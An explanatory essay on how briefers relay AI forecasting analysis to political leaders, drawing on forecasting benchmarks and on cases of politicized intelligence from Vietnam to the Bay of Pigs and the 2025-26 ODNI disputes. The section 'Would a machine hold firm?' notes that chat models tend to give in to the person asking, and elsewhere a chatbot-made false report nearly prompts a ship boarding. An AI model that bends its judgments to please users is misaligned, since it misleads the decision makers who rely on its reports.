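# How human briefers should relay superhuman AI analysis to political decision makers

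## What does a briefer do, and what changes when the analyst is a machine?

An intelligence briefer presents analysis, which someone else may have written, to a decision maker and answers questions about it. The decision maker is the elected or appointed leader who acts on the analysis. The analyst is whoever forms the judgment from the evidence, and usually works at some distance from the decision maker, so the briefer serves as the link between them. In *AI and Expertise*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Martin describes intelligence work as delegation. Decision makers have others observe and interpret events for them because they cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or watch its missile sites themselves.

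AI systems now add a link to this chain. On some kinds of questions, they forecast about as well as the best people or better, and intelligence agencies are building them into analysts' daily work. A leader will usually hear the system's judgment from a person who did not make it and may be unable to check how the system reached it. Leaders have always depended on experts whose reasoning they could not follow, so only parts of this problem are new.

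### From collected reports to the president

The President's Daily Brief is a classified collection of short articles that American intelligence agencies prepare each day for the president and a small group of senior officials. Suppose an analyst is drafting an article for it about two states that dispute a border. An agent reports that one state has cancelled its officers' leave, an intercepted call mentions fuel deliveries, and satellite photographs show more trains than usual at a railhead. The analyst, who has followed that state's army for years, weighs the three reports against its past behavior and writes that it will probably cross the border within 60 days. The draft also gives a confidence level, which rates the basis for the judgment separately from the probability of the event. The level here is low because the agent is new and the trains could have an innocent explanation.

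Colleagues at other agencies read the draft and object to parts of it. Editors move the judgment to the top and cut whatever a busy reader could do without. The briefer, often an analyst on a temporary posting, studies the finished book before dawn, phones the analyst who wrote the item with questions the president seems likely to ask, and decides what to raise first. The item may get two minutes. If the president wants to know why the army would move now, the briefer repeats what the analyst said on the phone or promises an answer for the next day.

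Larger questions go through a slower process. A National Intelligence Estimate is the American agencies' formal, agreed judgment about something unknown or still to come. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, runs the drafting. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which sits in the Cabinet Office, agrees assessments for ministers, and its members include policy department officials as well as agency heads. Several people have handled the wording even before any leader applies pressure. The arrangement stays reliable day to day partly because the briefer can go back and ask the person who reached the judgment.

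### Where AI has entered the chain

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report produced with no human involvement. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), which covers the same speech, states only that AI generated the report. Neither article gives the report's subject or readers, so its significance is hard to judge. It could have been a routine internal summary or an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions.

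Ellis says the CIA plans to put AI "co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms within two years. According to Defense One, they will help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sourcing and argument. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. Ellis promised that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but help with the wording of a key judgment can become help with the judgment itself, and key judgments are the sentences a leader is most likely to read. Pfaff (2026) writes in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that generative models now generate hypotheses, abstract and summarize, work that only people used to do.

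Some AI-generated products may already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says they do, but it makes the claim in a passage on satellite and drone imagery and gives no examples. The piece also lists questions that Ellis's analysts are still working on, including how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to attach to it.

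### What "superhuman" can mean

None of this makes the analysis better than a person's. To show that, someone has to score it, and scoring works best on forecasts.

Forecasters state probabilities, so a single forecast is seldom simply right or wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. A forecaster can meet this standard without being much help to a leader. Someone who knows that 30% of border standoffs end in fighting, and answers 30% every time, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a leader which standoff to worry about.

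The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts, and lower is better. Take three forecasts:

| Event | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceasefire lasts until March | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| A minister resigns | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A central bank raises rates | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

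The average is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.16. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone's calibration, and the middle one may have been reasonable.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, gives scores from October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, where lower is better. AI systems have since more or less closed that gap. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that these systems are typically frontier models inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts and tools.

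In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. It interprets the results as parity, not as evidence that AI forecasts better.

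The summer Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and bots. On August 20, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten spots, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The contest ended in September with AI systems in the top two places. *The Economist* reported that month that AI now beat some of the best human forecasters.

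In a separate Metaculus comparison on summer 2026 questions, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*; p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

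The questions in that comparison matter as much as the rankings. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in the spring round the bots answered 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound.

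Leaders often need to know what will happen *if* they act. About a year before Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected this skill to improve gradually. They would not guess whether the systems were yet better at it than the average smart person, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. There is hardly any evidence on how well AI answers causal questions, such as whether a policy would itself bring about the result, because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. The institute is using a computer strategy game, *Freeciv*, which researchers can rerun in this way. Forecasting skill also may not carry over between subjects. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI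 a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and AI then solved one.

"Superhuman analysis" means AI analysis on a kind of question where the system has measurably outperformed the best human analysts. The label is fair for some short-range questions with clear answers, but nobody has shown that AI outperforms the best analysts on one-off strategic judgments. In the border case, a president is likely to ask in the same two minutes whether the army will cross within 60 days, why it is massing, and what would make it stop. Only the first question resembles those in the tests, and the evidence for it is probably scarcer and more deceptive than it was in the tests.

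Forecasting may also have limits that neither people nor AI can pass. *The Economist*'s article on the Cup, which appeared in Croatian as Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), takes whether such limits exist as its key question. If they do, even the best forecaster available could be a poor guide.

### What differs from a human analyst

A briefer who doubts a colleague's judgment can ask what it rests on and listen to how the colleague answers. A forecasting system may have no single line of reasoning to ask about. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the Cassi AI system that led ForecastBench in July generates sub-questions and search queries, filters what it retrieves, and runs several models. Another model then analyzes their reasoning and issues the final forecast. Even a clear accompanying explanation can leave the briefer unsure which step most affected the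 forecast. Other developers keep their designs secret. A briefer can still test such a system by checking its record, but that takes a different skill from questioning a colleague.

Speed and volume change the job too. Alexander estimates that hiring superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. An AI forecaster will take any question immediately, but the surrounding checks have not sped up to match. The Cipher Brief notes that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate. It will be tempting to skip that wait. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson worries that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, without causing an immediate error that would reveal the problem. And a briefer who has a hundred new judgments each morning instead of a dozen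 has much more influence over what the decision maker sees, just by choosing which ones to present.

Answers also vary with the prompt. The system may return three different numbers when asked whether the army will cross the border, whether it will invade, and whether it will cross if its neighbor mobilizes, each defensible for its own question. Wording sways human analysts too, but a human analyst normally writes one draft and remembers writing it. Anyone can rerun a machine with almost no effort until it gives the number they want, and only provenance, the record of which sources, models, prompts and people produced a judgment, would reveal the reruns.

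Every user of a model is also exposed to the same errors. If five agencies consult five analysts and all five expect an attack, their agreement is evidence, but if the agencies all consult one model, they may be getting a single opinion five times. Different models can also rely on the same source. On ForecastBench's market questions, which come from prediction platforms, forecasters see the current market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of those scores, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to markets will change its forecast when the market moves, even when the right response to the news is to leave the forecast unchanged.

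Lastly, a company owns the analyst. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined to lift restrictions on using its tools for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary designated its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Ellis did not name Anthropic in the April speech but warned, in Defense One's account, that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it, and said the agency would spread its work across vendors. Using several vendors protects the CIA's access to AI analysis, but it helps the briefer less, because a track record belongs to a particular system and a replacement starts without one.

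### Distortion, laundering and over-deference

In the border example, the analyst is now an AI system. It analyzes the agent's report, the intercepted call, the photographs and several thousand other documents, and estimates a 70% chance of a crossing within 60 days, with low confidence.

Distortion is a change in the meaning or strength of a judgment between the analyst and the decision maker. Suppose the briefer, short of time, tells the president that the army is almost certain to cross, and the president takes that as 90%. The Brier score, where lower is better, can measure the effect. If the true chance is 70%, relaying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Relaying 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score as answering 50% to every question. The difference of 0.04 is twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. The comparison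 is rough because the questions differ, but careless wording can evidently reduce accuracy more than choosing a slightly worse forecaster over a very good one.

Laundering means presenting a judgment in a way that hides its origin or the choices that shaped it. For example, the briefer might give the right number but say "our analysts put it at 70%" when no human analyst formed that view. Or the staff might ask the AI the same question six times, get answers from 45% to 70%, and pass on the highest without mentioning the others, so the president doesn't know to ask about that choice.

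People can lose track of where a report came from without anyone acting in bad faith. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that in spring 2026 a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and found that a special operations analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Nothing in the story suggests that the chatbot was superhuman, but its output had gone out as an intelligence report and people had treated it as one.

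Over-deference is giving a source more weight than its record on that kind of question supports. This time the briefer faithfully relays the 70% estimate and the low confidence, says that the source is an AI system, and offers the prompt on request. The president has heard that such systems win forecasting contests, so he treats the crossing as settled and dismisses the view of an ambassador who has just met the army's commander. He is treating a good record on car deliveries and stock market filings as if it were a record on that army, which the system does not have. Briefers can also over-defer, by dropping their own doubts before the briefing.

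Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. Telling the president that the judgment came from a contest-winning machine avoids laundering it but encourages over-deference. A briefer who tries to prevent that over-deference launders the judgment if he leaves the machine out, or distorts it if he reports 70% as merely "possible".

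## How do political leaders bend the analysis they receive?

Suppose the president in the border example had told voters last month that the army across the border would never attack. The 70% estimate would now embarrass him, and everyone working on it would know that. Politicization means bending analysis, or its presentation, to suit a policy or a leader's wishes. American officials have debated how to prevent it for more than 70 years, and much of that debate is about how closely analysts should work with the people they serve.

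### Kent, Gates and the right distance

Sherman Kent was a Yale historian who worked in American intelligence during the Second World War and later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates. After the war his research unit moved to the State Department, which split it among its policy bureaus, so analysts answered to the officials whose policies they assessed. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote a book about what had gone wrong. According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent argued that good management could fix most of the problems but not the worst, which was that analysts skewed their work to fit a boss's wishes and fears.

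Kent therefore wanted analysts to have their own organization. He also wanted them to keep asking officials for guidance, and he conceded that too much distance from officials was the greater danger. In *The CIA and American Foreign Policy*, Gates (1987) repeats Kent's comparison of an overprotected analyst to a knight in so much armor that he is perfectly safe and completely useless.

Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986 and became the agency's director in 1991, complained that CIA officers could explain how every government made foreign policy except their own. He thought analysts who did not know what officials were trying to do could not give them anything relevant or timely, and that officials would ignore their work. He wanted every assessment to spell out what it meant for American policy. Davis, who taught CIA analysts at the time, recalls that they cited Kent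 to resist Gates's demands, although much of what Gates asked for was in Kent's 1949 book. Kent's emphasis had changed since then, and late in his career he warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" to mix with officials would "begin to serve power rather than truth".

Gates's critics thought his own record confirmed this. At his confirmation hearings in 1991, former analysts accused him of forcing reports to fit a hard line on the Soviet Union. One example was a paper arguing that Moscow had backed the 1981 attempt to kill the Pope. Gates disputed the charge, but The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction* treats two of the accusers as credible. If they were right, a manager who knew what the White House wanted put pressure on analysts without having to be told.

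Steinberg argues in *The Policymaker's Perspective* that most policymakers do not resist bad news if it is reliable and timely, but they often feel that analysts list obstacles and leave out opportunities. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist, made a sharper criticism in his 1949 review of Kent's book. He said the agencies treated the future "as a tape all printed up inside a machine" and saw their job as reading it out. Kendall wanted them to identify the causes that the United States could influence. A leader who is told only that the border crossing is 70% likely, and not what could change that, has some excuse for ignoring the forecast.

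The right distance between analysts and policymakers may also depend on the question. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) describes lectures Kent gave after he retired. Kent thought the two sides were too distant when it came to warnings, because officials knew analysts tended to overwarn and so discounted what they heard. He thought they were often too close when the question was an adversary's intentions. In September 1962 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Kent later asked four of the government's leading Soviet experts what they had believed at the time, and all four had agreed with the estimate.

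British analysts and policymakers work much more closely together than American ones do. Lamanna (2011) attributes this to incentives, whereas earlier scholars attributed it to culture. On this account, leaders have more to gain from bending intelligence in a larger, less secretive and less centralized government like the American one, so analysts there keep more distance to make it harder.

### Who is politicizing whom

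*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) also reports the political scientist Richard Betts's observation that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of "politicization" when they disagree with the other side's conclusions. An analyst whose draft comes back covered in corrections may suspect political motives when the editor saw thin evidence. An official who reads that his policy is failing may suspect that the author opposed it from the start. Gates wrote that in 21 years he had never heard anyone call an assessment biased if they agreed with it.

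Sometimes the official is right. Gates recalls that when Secretary of State Alexander Haig said the Soviets were behind international terrorism, CIA analysts set out to prove him wrong. Their early drafts left out extensive, well-documented Soviet support for terrorist groups. *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019) points out that the large literature on politicization has concentrated on pressure from above, so cases like this one have had less attention.

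Betts has argued that some politicization, depending on the definition, is unavoidable and even necessary. Someone has to decide which subjects matter to a leader and put the findings in terms the leader can use. He was long skeptical of more serious accusations of politicization. According to a review of one of his books in The American Interest (2007), he had to rethink his approach after the October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons.

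Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, argues that leaders start to pressure intelligence agencies after committing publicly to a controversial policy and overselling it, by exaggerating a threat or the progress of a war. When opponents ask for evidence, the leader presses the agencies to agree in public, because their support is unusually persuasive to people who assume they know secrets. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-policy relations and the problem of politicization*, tested this on three pairs of cases: Lyndon Johnson's handling of Vietnam intelligence at two different times, the Nixon and Ford administrations' handling of estimates of Soviet strategic forces, and the American and British governments before the Iraq war. Domestic politics explained the pattern better than personalities or the organization of the agencies did. So few cases cannot show how often overselling leads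 to pressure, but the account does explain why Johnson first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and politicized it only later, when he needed the agencies to back him in public.

### Forms of pressure

Curlee sorts the pressure leaders put on analysts into direct manipulation, indirect politicization, cherry-picking and retaliation. Direct manipulation means demanding a different conclusion or installing people who will supply one. Her main example is the 1967 dispute over how many enemy fighters were in Vietnam.

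In 1967 the Johnson administration was telling the public that American forces in Vietnam, commanded by General William Westmoreland, were wearing the enemy down. The military put enemy strength at just under 300,000. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, concluded from captured documents that this figure left out many people, chiefly part-time village militia, and that a full count might reach half a million or more. Military officers replied that the militia were lightly armed, often very old or very young, and not soldiers in any useful sense. That position was defensible, but in August the command in Saigon also cabled Washington that the higher figure would clash with the image of success it had been projecting. In November the agencies agreed on an estimate that kept the militia out of the total, and the CIA's director approved it over Adams's objections.

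About ten weeks later the enemy attacked more than a hundred cities and towns in the Tet Offensive. Curlee writes that the scale of the attack exposed the suppressed numbers. It was an imperfect test, since the dispute was largely about militia and the attack could not show how many militia there were, but it badly damaged the claim that the enemy was running out of strength. The officers had been able to get the lower total without forging a report, by winning an argument about which categories to add up.

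Pressure can be much cruder than that, and can include changing the briefing itself. In March 2005, Curlee was a junior analyst in Baghdad when a general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. He also changed "minimal progress" to "progress". He was due to speak to the president within the hour. He told her to print the result, and she did.

In the indirect form, leaders give no order but signal the answer they want through the questions they choose, how often they ask, and whom they invite to meetings. Curlee counts the 1970s estimates of Soviet strategic forces as an example, because the Nixon and Ford administrations pressed for tougher judgments without dictating them. Gates lists the methods as asking carefully phrased questions, withholding information, broadening or narrowing the issue, and, on rare occasions, outright intimidation. An analyst who gives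 way under this pressure can honestly believe that the other side had the better argument. Some analysts give way before anyone asks. *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal* (Rovner, 2015) uses "soft politicization" for the temptation to soften a judgment to keep access to a leader.

Officials cherry-pick when they use the intelligence that suits them and ignore the rest, without changing the analysts' work. During the secret arms sales to Iran in the mid-1980s, according to Gates, officials with their own agenda misused or ignored the CIA's formal assessments. In 1985 no CIA expert believed Iran was losing its war with Iraq, and only one or two believed its support for terrorism was waning, yet both ideas helped justify the sales. Gates says he saw officials use raw reports and assessments selectively in five administrations. The best-known case is the selective use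 of weapons reporting before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Retaliation punishes the people who wrote an unwelcome judgment. It can also shape future analysis, because other analysts see what happened. In the United States, this kind of work requires a security clearance, so an official who can revoke clearances can end careers without a trial or even a dismissal.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

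In late January 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether a criminal gang called Tren de Aragua was invading the United States on the orders of Venezuela's government. Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, had posed the question. Curlee, who passed it on as a National Security Council official, says its wording nearly matched that of the Alien Enemies Act. That 1798 law lets the government remove citizens of a country that is invading the United States or is in a declared war with it.

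Emily Harding reconstructs what followed, largely from press reports, in CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*. The council answered in late February that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang. Trump invoked the act anyway on March 15, and five days later *The New York Times* reported the finding. On March 24 Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's head to "rethink" the assessment. He wanted a new one by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense". On April 3 he wrote that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS". The council's final memo, dated April 7, added some context but kept the conclusion.

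The FBI dissented in part. Its analysts concluded from interviews with detained migrants that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies abroad. The other agencies knew about the interviews but discounted them because the detainees had reasons to tell incriminating stories.

CSIS offers an innocent explanation as well as a political one. A month had passed, new interviews had come in, and policymakers normally ask analysts to look again. Harding objects when the request comes with pressure for a particular result. Gabbard's office called the *Times* story about the emails false and fabricated. But if the April 3 message is genuine, it is hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation, because the sender justifies the rewrite by citing the political harm the document might do and mentions no new evidence.

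In May, Gabbard fired the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her deputy chief of staff called them "Biden holdovers" and said Gabbard dismissed them "because they politicized intelligence", according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee called the firings a purge over an inconvenient report. Each side was accusing the other of politicizing intelligence, much as Betts described.

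The administration also fired the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service. Curlee's interpretation is that it did so because the agency's damage assessments contradicted the president in the run-up to the war with Iran. She cites no document for that motive comparable to the Venezuela emails.

The dispute extended to older work in February 2026, when the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products that fell short of its standards and were not independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds from the past decade, and an internal CIA review reached the same conclusion. The agency published redacted versions of three, which covered women's role in white extremist recruitment, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East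 and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. One of the three dates from Trump's first term, which is weak evidence that the board was not simply targeting work from Democratic administrations. But the choice of subjects supports critics who think the products were singled out for their topics, and outsiders cannot judge the 16 that the CIA did not release.

On July 16, 2026, Trump alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election. A White House task force had assembled a mass release of classified material to support the claim. The intelligence agencies had agreed that Beijing did not try to affect the result, so the release used raw reports to dispute their finished analysis. Publishing raw reports can let citizens check the experts, but only if readers can tell what each report is. Curlee describes a three-page CIA note in the release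 with no date, serial number, authoring office or description of sources. A more equivocal note on Venezuela, written by the CIA's own analysts, included all of these details.

The administration says it is restoring objectivity and ending the use of intelligence as a political weapon. Part of its case is sound. Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found that the timetable was rushed, that teams kept too much from each other, and that the Steele dossier, a collection of unproven allegations about Trump, was included over senior analysts' objections. Curlee accepts that these were problems, but replies that a bipartisan Senate inquiry upheld the assessment and that correcting it did not require the administration to refer a former CIA director for criminal investigation. In August 2025 Gabbard also revoked 37 security clearances, including that of a respected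 Russia expert. Even when an assessment is biased, the response to it can still be retaliation. A genuine correction identifies an error of evidence or reasoning that an analyst with different politics could check, which the public explanation for the Venezuela firings did not do.

The effect on analysts is harder to measure, because they mostly censor themselves by not writing papers. In July 2026, Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* reported on a survey in which CIA analysts worried about political influence on their objectivity. In November, Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee from January, said there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitate to write on controversial topics. Himes is a Democrat preparing to investigate a Republican administration, but he also cited a legally required survey that he said showed the workforce had begun to feel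 "very real political pressure" in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*.

### Would a machine hold firm?

An AI system has no pension, clearance or next job to lose, so leaders can't pressure it by threatening retaliation. If the council's analyst had been a model, it could have given the same answer to the tenth request as to the first. But it could also have given in sooner than Collins did, because chat models tend to agree with the person asking.

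Most of the methods above don't depend on fear, however. Carefully phrased questions work on a machine too. A good system would probably answer no if asked whether Venezuela's government directs the gang's operations in the United States, but it might answer yes, as the FBI did, if asked whether any Venezuelan officials help gang members to migrate. Both answers could be right, and a leader can choose the question that yields the more useful one. An aide could also withhold information, for example by giving the system the migrants' interviews without the explanation of why most agencies distrusted them.

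Standing instructions are a more direct way to bend analysis. The people who run a model can tell it to treat law enforcement interviews as reliable, or to count only full-time soldiers as enemy forces, and it will apply that rule to every question. The second instruction would have produced the lower Vietnam total without a dispute. Kent wanted analysts to accept guidance about what officials needed to know, but to keep out the officials' preferences about the answer. A model receives both as text in the same set of instructions, where a single sentence can contain both.

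Michael Ellis, who led the internal review that endorsed action on the 19 products, announced two months later that AI co-workers at the CIA would compare drafts with tradecraft standards. If the agency's leaders came to treat certain topics as signs of bias, the AI could flag those topics in every draft before a human editor saw it.

People also resist in ways that leave a record. The emails about Venezuela became public after officials circulated them, apparently because some were worried. Collins held to the council's conclusion, and his dismissal caused a public row. But an agency could replace a model that gave unwelcome answers, and the change would look like ordinary purchasing.

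The company behind the model does have a reason to avoid embarrassing the government if it wants the government's goodwill. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as Director of National Intelligence, to lead a White House task force on AI. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes its job as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, among others. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Gold (2026) writes in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton has had mostly positive reviews so far and that the task force is using existing law to make the companies behave responsibly. Nothing suggests that he has used one job to influence the other, but the official who oversees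 the agencies' estimates now also leads the White House's dealings with firms whose systems may help write them.

Even if an AI can't be intimidated, leaders can still pressure the briefer who presents its analysis, because the briefer has a career to lose. The general in Baghdad edited the slide without changing the data. Rovner's account suggests that leaders will be more tempted to apply such pressure as the AI's reputation grows, because they press hardest for the endorsements that persuade people most. A president who can say that the world's best forecaster agrees with him has a stronger argument than one who cites a committee of unnamed officials.

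A model makes it much easier to check how far leaders influenced an analysis. Nobody can rerun the council's work of March 2025 to see what it would have concluded without the emails. But an outsider could ask a model the same question in neutral words, without the standing instructions, and see how far the answer moved. If the estimated chance that Caracas directs the gang fell from 60% to 10%, the wording and instructions probably accounted for most of the original estimate. The outsider would need the files, the model and the original instructions, however, and in February and July 2026 the CIA and the White House decided for themselves what outsiders could see.

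## Why does analysis change on its way to a leader even without pressure?

A judgment can change on its way to a leader even if nobody pressures the briefer and everyone does their job properly. In the border example, the agent's short record and the innocent explanation for the trains can easily get lost between the analyst and the president.

*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1958) describes "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient has little to check it against and mostly has to trust the sender. No large organization could work otherwise, since a president could not review every photograph and intercept. But the next person up tends to treat the conclusion as a fact and build on it. March and Simon thought this gave power to whoever absorbed the uncertainty, and they expected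 it to happen closer to the source when the evidence was complex. An AI system that turns several thousand documents into an estimate of "70%" has absorbed most of the uncertainty before a briefer sees anything.

### The Bay of Pigs

In January 1961 President Kennedy inherited a CIA plan to land a brigade of Cuban exiles near the town of Trinidad and set off a revolt against Fidel Castro. He asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to evaluate it, and a committee under Brigadier General David Gray did the work. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) reports that the CIA group's apparent lack of organization shocked the committee, which gave the Chiefs a somewhat pessimistic verdict.

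On February 3, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, a memorandum with 17 conclusions. They expected the landing to succeed even against light opposition. But against "moderate, determined resistance", the force's supply arrangements would be inadequate, and without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead. The Chiefs warned that they knew about the exiles' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports. In the final conclusion, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success", without giving a probability.

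Even within the memorandum, "fair chance" refers to two different outcomes. The detailed annex applies it to one of the force's objectives, holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and inspire uprisings. The conclusions apply it to "ultimate success", which in context seems to mean Castro's overthrow, a harder goal.

According to *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), Gray told the historian Peter Wyden some fifteen years later that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at roughly three in ten. Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. He may have remembered a lower number because he knew how the invasion ended. Bates and Rosenbloom also describe the committee as pessimistic, but they relied on Wyden too, so their account doesn't independently confirm Gray's. However, the Chiefs had written to McNamara on January 27 that the plan did "not assure the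 accomplishment of the objective", so they did have doubts before the invasion.

Readers understood the phrase in incompatible ways. McNamara said shortly after the invasion that he had known the Chiefs thought the plan was unlikely to work. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, said the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Kennedy came to believe the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

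The CIA then summarized the summary in a paper that Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, prepared on February 17 to argue for the landing. *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick* (Kirkpatrick, 1961) reproduces the paper. Bissell quoted "fair chance" accurately, but the passage does not mention the supply problem or the second-hand reports. In his conclusions he wrote that the force had a "good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least causing a damaging civil war. The two statements are compatible, because one of two outcomes is at least as likely as either alone, but a busy reader would probably have noticed only that "fair" had become "good".

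| When (1961) | Whose judgment | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | The Joint Chiefs, as Gray recalled it | About 3 in 10 |
| February 3 | The Joint Chiefs, in writing | "Fair chance" |
| February 17 | Bissell, in writing | "Good chance" of overthrow or civil war |
| Week before the landing | Bissell, as Robert Kennedy recalled it | About 2 in 3 |

The last figure was Bissell's own estimate, and by then the plan had changed. Kennedy had found the Trinidad landing too conspicuous, so in March the CIA worked out alternatives within a few days. The Chiefs spent about an hour on them and judged the Bay of Pigs the best, but they still preferred Trinidad. After the invasion failed, a study group under General Maxwell Taylor asked whether anyone had presented that preference at Kennedy's meeting of March 16. The group's *Memorandum for the Record* gives the answer as "I don't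 think so."

The move also eliminated a fallback. Near Trinidad, a defeated force could have retreated into the mountains and fought on as guerrillas, but the mountains were 80 miles from the Bay of Pigs, beyond swamps. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed this out to Kennedy. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, which condenses the official record, reports that Bissell told him on March 29 that a failed force would have to withdraw from Cuba altogether. If so, Kennedy did not absorb the correction, because on April 8 he was still saying that the men could "melt into the mountains".

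A number might also have been dropped before it reached the leader. Officers who inspected the exiles' camp in February put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and reported that the effort would fail without surprise. Together, these judgments imply at most a 15% chance of success. According to Bates and Rosenbloom, the Chiefs wrote in their next report that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

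Bates and Rosenbloom write that the Chiefs held back because they considered themselves "briefing officers" on another agency's operation and thought it impertinent to volunteer opinions. Kennedy took their lack of criticism for approval. He said afterwards that he would overrule advisers on the minimum wage without hesitation, but that one always assumes the military and intelligence people have "some secret still not available to ordinary mortals".

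We don't know how much a clearer phrase would have changed. McNamara understood the odds and backed the invasion anyway, because he thought it was the best opportunity the United States would get. Kennedy might have done the same, but he would have known the risk.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and had biological weapons, including mobile facilities for making them. Both judgments were wrong. *Case Study: Iraq* (Robb–Silberman commission, 2005) blamed thin evidence and poor analysis, but also criticized how the agencies had communicated their findings.

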